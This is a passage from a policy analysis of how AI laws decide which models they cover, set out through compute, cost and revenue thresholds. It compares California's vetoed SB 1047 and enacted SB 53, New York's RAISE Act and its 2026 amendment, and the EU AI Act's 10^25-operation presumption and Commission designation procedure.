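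Mowshowitz therefore wrote that "the 10^26 requirement is dead". He still hoped the change would make little practical difference, because the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a run, and a company that spent less would probably be behind them and could have claimed the exemption anyway. The committee then removed the exemption, which left the cost test as the only relief for developers behind the frontier. That test was based on how much they spent and required no evidence of what their models could do.

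The cost test also limited the state's power to correct mistakes. The Assembly committee wanted an adjustable compute figure partly because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous. In the worked example, such a model costs $14 million to train, so it would have failed the cost test even if the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25. At $2 per chip-hour, the agency could not have reached any model below about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and cheaper computing would have raised that minimum. The committee recognised part of this problem, noting that legislators might have to change the dollar amount if 10^26 models became both cheap and dangerous.

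### Assessing a model before use or release

Once a model was covered, its developer had to evaluate it. The duties began before training, when the developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. AGORA's copy of the bill lists four more duties before the developer could release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance:

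- Assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm".
- Record the tests and results in enough detail for other people to repeat them.
- Take reasonable care to put suitable safeguards in place.
- Take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, back to it.

A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

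The developer could not use or release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable such a harm. This ban works like a second tier, although the bill never calls it one. Compute and cost determined whether the bill covered a model, and an assessment of the model's capabilities and safeguards determined whether the developer could use or release it. The ban also applied to use inside the company, so a developer could not avoid the assessment by not releasing the model.

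Unlike the Responsible Advanced AI Act, the bill set no score that would stop a model. The developer made the first judgment, and from 2026 an independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had met its duties. The developer also had to send the Attorney General a signed statement with the results of its assessment within 30 days of first using or releasing the model.

In a dispute, a court could have considered how rigorous the developer's investigation was and how its safety protocol compared with those of similar companies. A developer that tested its model carelessly would therefore have been in a weak position, even if the result was reassuring.

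The August amendments also changed the assessment. Until then, the bill had required developers to specify their tests before training. Calvin explains that testing often involves trial and revision, so the final version required them to record specific tests before deployment instead. The same amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a standard already familiar from negligence law.

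They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or about $14 million and $42 million for the model in the worked example. A developer that skipped its assessment but caused no harm or imminent threat would have faced no civil penalty, although the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an order against it.

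### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he rejected the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also thought the bill was too strict on large models because it ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so would apply demanding standards even to basic tasks. The law firm Foley (2024) contrasts the bill on this point with Colorado's AI bill, which regulates models by business sector or application.

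Newsom was right that the bill would miss some dangerous small models. Legislators had made this problem worse in June by removing the performance clause, which would have covered smaller models that matched the general ability of large ones. The clause would have done less about specialised models because it relied on benchmarks of general performance. SB 1047 also had no equivalent of Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models. These gaps are a better reason to add a second trigger than to leave the largest models without any rules.

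Newsom's complaint about basic tasks is less convincing for the harms this bill covers. A developer that releases a general model cannot know whether a user will ask it for a recipe or for help with a weapon, so it has to assess the model before anyone chooses a use. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* responds that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes much of the bill, though the ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable risks went further.

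Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. This fits what he said in June, that he did not want the bill to cover start-ups or people making smaller models. He saw leaving them out as a deliberate choice to spare them the cost of compliance. The Assembly committee had also judged it possible but unlikely that a model like GPT-4, at around a tenth of the compute threshold, could cause a critical harm.

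The bill offered one safeguard for smaller models, which was that employees of a covered developer could report a dangerous model to the Attorney General even if the law did not cover that model. This would have helped only at companies that also had a covered model, so it would not have affected a start-up working solely on small biological models.

Newsom said the choice was between using cost and compute thresholds and evaluating a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". He did not say how the second option would work. If a law covered models according to their actual risks, someone would have to evaluate a very large number of small models to find out which ones it covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he convened experts after the veto to study the question, and their report led to Wiener's narrower SB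 53.

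## California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: compute, then company revenue

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold but replaces its cost test with a test of the developer's annual revenue. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires developers to publish information and report serious incidents, and those with enough revenue must also explain how they decide whether a model is dangerous. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't forbid the release of dangerous models. New York lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with compute and cost tests much like SB 1047's. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced most of its text with SB 53's.

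### Two tiers of developer

The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), builds its tiers from three definitions:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute.
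- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53's definition of a foundation model leaves out specialised models, regardless of their compute. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably not count as a foundation model, so SB 53 does not cover the small, specialised models that Newsom worried about in his veto.

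The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only the main run, which would put the same model below the threshold.

The wording may leave a gap when two unrelated companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another adds 3 × 10^25. The finished model seems to be a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, and neither company has. On a plain reading, nobody would have any duties under the law for this model.

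The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. It also counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation is in the upper tier. A start-up that has raised billions but sold little is in the lower tier, even if a very large company owns a minority stake without controlling it. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 would not enter the upper tier until January 2028.

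### Duties that depend on capability evaluations

A developer can work out its tier without testing a model, but several of the upper tier's duties are hard to meet without such tests. Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

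| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Does it need a capability evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model, including its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | All frontier developers | No, though some incidents call for a judgment about increased risk |
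| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No |
| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | All frontier developers | No |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yes, in practice |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and their results to the report on each new model | Large frontier developers | Yes |
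| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Yes |

A frontier AI framework sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside evaluators. Another of the ten is how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

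Under the law, the developer chooses these thresholds and assesses whether the model has reached them. It bases its safeguards on the results, and reviews both when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively inside the company. When it releases the model, it publishes a summary of the assessments.

Suppose two companies train equally capable models, using 3 × 10^26 operations each, but one has $2 billion in revenue and the other $40 million. The first must explain how it tests for dangerous abilities and publish a summary of the results. The second must state which languages its model supports and what the model is for, but does not have to publish any assessment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

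Even in the upper tier, neither state requires any particular test, which leaves it unclear how much testing a developer needs to do (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the duty under SB 53 as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses, reduces and manages catastrophic risks. Read literally, "whether" would allow a developer to say that it does no assessments. That reading is hard to reconcile with SB 53 itself, which defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" these risks.

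A developer that publishes a framework must also follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to keep them vague. The Attorney General can check whether a company kept a promise to run a named test before every release, but it would be much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider relevant evidence". A company can also change its thresholds without approval, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

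Gluck and the Assembly committee both describe the penalty clause as applying only to large frontier developers. A developer in the lower tier that failed to publish its report would break the law but apparently face no civil penalty under that clause.

### The working group's advice on thresholds

The experts Newsom convened after the veto influenced the design considerably. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can apply them, how easily the developer can measure the result, and whether outsiders can verify it. It concluded that no single threshold would suit every policy.

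In a passage quoted in the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, the group wrote that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as an initial filter to identify, with little effort, developers who may need closer scrutiny. It still thought compute might be a better measure than dataset size or monetary cost, because those are difficult to compare across developers.

The group was more critical of tests based on company size. It said small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Company-wide figures can also bring in large, established businesses from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The group advised legislators to let officials replace the measures as well as change the numerical thresholds.

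SB 53 follows the advice about a first filter but uses revenue as the second test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued in a letter, quoted in the committee's September analysis, that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the working group in support.

Because a company must meet both tests, the working group's worry about companies in other industries mostly doesn't apply. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it also trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The group's worry about small developers remains. But at least in the passages the committee quoted, the trade associations did not explain how a law could sort models by risk without first requiring someone to evaluate them.

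Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first claim is weaker than the second, because a well-funded start-up can afford to train a frontier model long before it earns $500 million a year.

### Amendments between July and September 2025

The 8 July version of the bill had only one tier. According to the committee's July analysis, it covered any developer that had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer's duties also applied to its smaller foundation models, although it could explain in its safety protocol why it had excluded some of them as harmless.

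From 2027, the Attorney General would have updated the definition by regulation. The committee thought these updates could add measures of capability or money. But the Attorney General could not have added developers that were poorer or significantly behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

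The Assembly committee made two changes to the tests and thresholds at its hearing on 16 July. First, developers would have to disclose their capability thresholds, report test results against them and describe the safeguards they applied. The committee pointed out that leading companies already did this. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The committee argued that published thresholds would let outside experts test models against the same standard and check developers' claims.

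That only works if the threshold is precise and the outsider has enough access to the model. Two evaluators can't be expected to agree on whether a model meets a standard such as "meaningful help" unless the standard comes with a test and a passing score. The committee also wanted developers to notify the Attorney General the first time a model crossed certain of their thresholds, but the reporting section of the enacted law doesn't require this.

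Second, the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal for a transparency law. The committee presented this as a response to the working group's doubts about how well compute identifies the models that need scrutiny. It is an odd response, because the revenue test only excludes some of the developers that meet the compute threshold. It did achieve the committee's other aim of sparing start-ups.

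Further amendments on 5 September produced the present law. The committee's September analysis lists the main changes to its scope and enforcement:

- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Frontier developers below that threshold got their own tier, with a short report in place of the full set of duties.
- Foundation models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer dropped out entirely, including those made by large companies.
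- The Attorney General lost the power to change the definitions.
- The annual audits due to start in 2030 disappeared, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The higher revenue threshold moved a company with, say, $300 million in revenue from the full duties to the short report. The July version would also have required a large developer to assess any model below the compute threshold that was as dangerous as its biggest one, or justify leaving it out, but the final law requires neither.

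The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions in an annual report, first due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes. The committee expected the department could recommend criteria based on capability. The statute, however, requires the department to consider three other factors: whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

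These closely match the three qualities the working group used to compare thresholds, and a capability test does badly on all of them. The department may recommend a capability trigger, but its instructions favour measures like compute and revenue. That could change if Congress adopted a capability test, because the department is also instructed to align with federal definitions where they fit the law's purposes.

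The legislature acknowledged in its findings, as they appear in AGORA's copy of the statute, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that this may require another law.

### RAISE as New York lawmakers passed it

The RAISE Act reached the same threshold differently. The June 2025 text, archived as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a frontier model to use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. Its rule for pricing compute was nearly the same as SB 1047's, but it covered only the final training run, so abandoned runs and early experiments clearly did not count.

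Under the text, a model could also qualify through knowledge distillation, which means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. For example, a developer might have a large model answer millions of questions and then train a small model to reproduce the answers. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a threshold based on its own training compute would not cover it.

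RAISE covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill set no minimum cost, so it would have covered even a model that a student cheaply distilled from a frontier model. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used in the SB 1047 example, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the main compute threshold.

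The distillation rule was harder to apply than a count of operations. AGORA's copy defines distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" but doesn't specify how similar they must be. Someone would have had to evaluate both models' capabilities to know whether the law covered the smaller one, although the law otherwise used compute and cost to decide which models it covered.

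A developer that trained a smaller model on the output of another company's larger one might not have known whether the larger model met the compute and cost tests, because companies don't always publish those figures. The definition of distillation was also limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers. A developer that had the larger model score the smaller one's attempts, and trained on those scores, could have argued that this wasn't distillation.

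All of RAISE's duties fell on "large developers", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The spending condition mattered only to companies that had trained nothing but distilled models, since any full-sized frontier model had already cost over $100 million by itself. A company whose distilled models cost $30 million each would have become a large developer only after training its fourth.

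The distillation rule would therefore have applied mainly to smaller models from companies the law already covered. An outside company could have distilled one very capable model for $30 million and had no duties, even though its model met the definition of a frontier model.

RAISE had a single tier, with stricter duties than SB 53's. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a safety protocol that described its testing in detail, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. As under SB 1047, this ban worked like a second tier based on a judgment about danger.

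### The 2026 amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it in the new year. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the June text.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
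|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations, counting later modifications |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute | No separate rule |
| Full duties apply to | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Lower tier | None | All other frontier developers |
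| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

New York made the change mainly to match California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) that the late amendments were meant to bring RAISE closer to SB 53, and an article in the National Law Review says the switch to revenue came from Hochul's negotiations. The match lets developers work out their tier once for both states. Neither account suggests that officials found revenue a better guide to risk than compute cost.

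The definitions in *S. 8828* contain neither the $100 million cost test nor the rule on distilled models, although the National Law Review also says the amended law keeps both. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly says the change adopts California's criteria for which models the law covers.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the new upper tier narrower, which is true for many young companies. A start-up that spent $150 million on one training run but earned only $50 million a year had every duty under the June text and now has only the basic ones. But the lower tier now covers some developers that the June text did not. For example, a developer that trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $90 million is now a frontier developer.

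A company with high revenue and a cheap training run goes from having no duties to having all of them. This will become more common if computing prices keep falling.

Small distilled models are no longer covered. Training one is probably a new training run, not a modification of the larger model, so the larger model's compute would not count towards the smaller model's total. A company could therefore publish a full risk assessment for its largest model and nothing for a distilled version with much the same abilities. The change removed the most awkward part of the June trigger, which was also the only part that covered dangerous abilities passed from a large model to a small one.

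New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts university research. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. Gluck thinks the verb may make no practical difference, but "in detail" could help the Attorney General challenge a framework with vague thresholds.

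New York also gives the Department of Financial Services a larger role than any California agency has under SB 53. A new office within the department will oversee the law. Large frontier developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Morrison Foerster reports that the office has broad power to make rules and can require further reports or publications. It could perhaps use this power to ask for more information about capability evaluations. It would probably need the legislature to change the tiers, since under the amended text the office is to recommend updates to the law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

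### Audits in Illinois, and who is covered

California dropped a requirement for annual audits of whether a developer had complied with its own safety protocol. RAISE had no audit requirement when New York lawmakers passed it. Illinois SB 315, which lawmakers approved in 2026, requires audits for one tier of developers.

The laws probably cover few companies so far. CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, which would mean at most three developers had a known frontier model. The true number could be higher, partly because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, but New York's office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements. That list will be the first official record of which companies are in the upper tier.

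## The EU AI Act: compute as a presumption of capability

The EU AI Act puts a model in the stricter of its two tiers if the model has "high-impact capabilities", whereas California and New York assign developers to tiers by compute and revenue. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, can contest this presumption. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also move a model trained with less compute into the stricter tier.

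### The two tiers

The lower tier covers all general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Many developers would struggle to apply that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt.

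The Act's definition of a general-purpose model prevails when it conflicts with the guidelines' compute threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

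Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models "with systemic risk", the upper tier, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The open-source exemption does not apply in this tier.

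Both tiers leave out narrow models, as SB 53 does, so the Commission probably could not designate a model trained only on protein sequences, however dangerous it was.

### From compute estimate to classification

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the leading models improve, whereas the performance clause in the April version of SB 1047 stayed at the 2024 level.

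The procedure, from the European Commission's *Article 52* page and the guidelines, works like this:

1. Before the main pre-training run, the provider estimates the total compute it will use.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps monitoring the total and gives notice if it later expects to cross the line.
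3. The provider may include arguments that, "exceptionally", its model poses no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. The provider's upper-tier duties continue to apply while it decides.
5. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

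The early notice gives the Commission time to prepare. Under the code of practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply, a provider must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of giving notice. The framework includes risk tiers that the provider defines for itself.

A model could remain in the upper tier after newer models overtake it, because the Act provides no obvious way to remove it. The provider must submit any arguments against the classification with its notification, and under Article 52, only models that the Commission has designated can be reassessed.

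### The Annex XIII criteria

The Commission uses the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to decide whether to designate a model, and only one of them mainly measures capability.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Proxy for capability |
| Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Proxy for capability |
| Training compute, or estimates of training cost, time or energy use | Proxy for capability |
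| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Mostly a proxy, though the annex also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy and access to tools | Capability |
| Reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | Proxy for impact |
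| Number of registered end users | Proxy for impact |

The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no minimum number that a model must meet. The Commission can therefore treat strong evaluation results as decisive even for a small model that was cheap to train. Training cost was a fixed condition in SB 1047, but in the annex it is only one way of indicating how much compute a developer used.

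### Which operations count

The presumption depends on "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission's guidelines interpret this broadly. As a rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, even for synthetic data that they later discard. If a provider generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not have to count:

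- evaluations and red-team tests
- failed experiments that only taught the researchers something
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of separate reward models, which score another model's answers during training
- the original training of a larger model used for distillation.

These rules can decide a model's classification. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 32 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. A model with 400 billion parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this took another 4 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to about 7.8 × 10^24.

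If the larger model generated 10 trillion tokens and the company discarded half, generating the text would take 8 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. If the synthetic text were public, the company would count only the 3.8 × 10^24 operations used for training, even though the smaller model would have learned the same things in each case.

A provider can also estimate compute from the chips it uses and how long it uses them. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. With those figures, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

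The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25, for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25.

### When a modification creates a new provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

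For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. If the original model was in the upper tier, a company that exceeded the threshold would have to notify the Commission and take on that tier's duties. The Act would presume that the modified model also had high-impact capabilities.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for an upper-tier original and a third of 10^23 for any other. This puts modifiers at a disadvantage when the original developer doesn't disclose its compute. If the original took 10^26 operations, a company that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, but one that didn't know could use only a tenth as much.

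The one-third rule partly closes a gap that SB 53 leaves open for models that two unrelated companies train in turn. If one company uses 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 3 × 10^24, the second has added more than a third of the original compute and becomes the provider of a model with 1.1 × 10^25. If the first uses 8.5 × 10^24 and the second adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is the same, but the second company stays below a third. Under the indicator, neither company is then the provider of a model above the 10^25 threshold. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

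The ratio is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. The California committee examining SB 1047 was worried about a small fine-tuning run on roughly 200,000 tokens. On the Llama model, that run would take about 5 × 10^17 operations, about 26 million times less than the one-third threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach its threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A modification that used little compute but removed a model's safeguards could still significantly change its systemic risk, but someone would have to test the modified model to show this.

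### A weak model above the line

Suppose a provider plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The provider expects a mediocre model, perhaps because it is using older methods, and wants to stay out of the upper tier.

The provider must give notice before training and include whatever it knows about the model's expected abilities. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as architecture, training data and expected use of tools. At this stage the provider has only forecasts, which it would normally base on tests of smaller models.

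The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. At 1.5 times the threshold, compute is fairly weak evidence that a model matches the most advanced models, especially now that a few models have passed 10^26. But the Commission still has to compare the model's expected performance with that of the most advanced models before it can accept the provider's claim.

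The provider benefits from a low forecast of the model's capability and, if it has already trained the model, from a low test score. It therefore has little reason to put much effort into elicitation. If the Commission accepts a forecast and the finished model performs much better, the provider must notify the Commission again. This requirement protects the public only if the provider or the Commission tests the finished model properly.

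A provider can also admit that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The guidelines don't accept safeguards as grounds for this argument, because a model with safeguards still has risks that the provider must keep assessing. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

### A strong model below the line

The distilled model has 32 billion parameters and a total of 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which puts it below the compute threshold. If it performs as well as the leading models, it has high-impact capabilities under Article 51 and already belongs in the upper tier, because the threshold only creates a presumption and doesn't exempt models below it.

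Article 52 appears to require notice whenever a model has such capabilities. Under the guidelines' narrower interpretation, which applies until the Commission adds other indicators, a provider has to give notice only if its model crosses the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of an upper-tier model. The provider of the distilled model could therefore be subject to the upper-tier duties without having to tell the Commission about the model. It might not know that the duties applied unless it had compared the model with its competitors' best.

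The scientific panel could alert the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. The Commission could also demand information or evaluate the model. If it designated the model under Annex XIII, the provider would have to comply as soon as it learned of the decision. This process starts only if someone notices that a fairly small model performs unusually well.

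Designation for reach could be an exception, because the Commission could count a model's business users without testing what the model can do. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, proposes a way to measure reach. The study covers risks such as bias, which matter more when many people use a model. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider could reasonably challenge a designation based only on user numbers.

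### How the Commission could measure capability

The Act doesn't specify which tests show that a model matches the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining results from varied benchmarks with principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few numbers that keep most of the differences between models. The Commission could then place the weak model and the distilled one on the same scale as the most advanced models.

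A scale like this would measure general ability better than danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a trigger that combines capability with safety benchmarks, including ones for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still developing. Both proposals come from external studies and don't necessarily represent the Commission's position.

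Recital 111 of the Act says officials should adjust the compute threshold over time to account for such changes and supplement it with capability benchmarks. It also says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, a much higher standard than Heim and Koessler think compute can meet.

### Five to fifteen providers, or hundreds of models

The independent chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that the 10^25 threshold may soon cover more than the most advanced models, citing estimates of "hundreds of such models within a few years".

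The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one provider can release many models. The counts from CSIS and Sexton are also far below the forecast. Still, the concern seems justified, because the number of models above a fixed threshold grows every year, while the most advanced models will always be few.

The chairs suggest that the Commission raise the threshold, create a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capability, or state that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Raising the threshold would be simplest, but by CSIS's count, raising it to 10^26 would have left only three models above it. Efficient models could also stay below a higher threshold more easily. The other suggestions would require the Commission to evaluate models or decide where the frontier lies.

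### The rules in practice by late 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect that day, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public record of a later change to the threshold, any designation of a model, any decision on a provider's rebuttal, or the list of upper-tier models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish. The Commission may have made decisions without announcing them.

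The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

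Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. He also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify both compute use and evaluation results. Verifying compute would show whether a provider should have given notice, but the Commission would need to check evaluation results to judge whether a model above the compute threshold is weak or one below it is strong.

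## Federal bills of 2025 and 2026: compute, then spending

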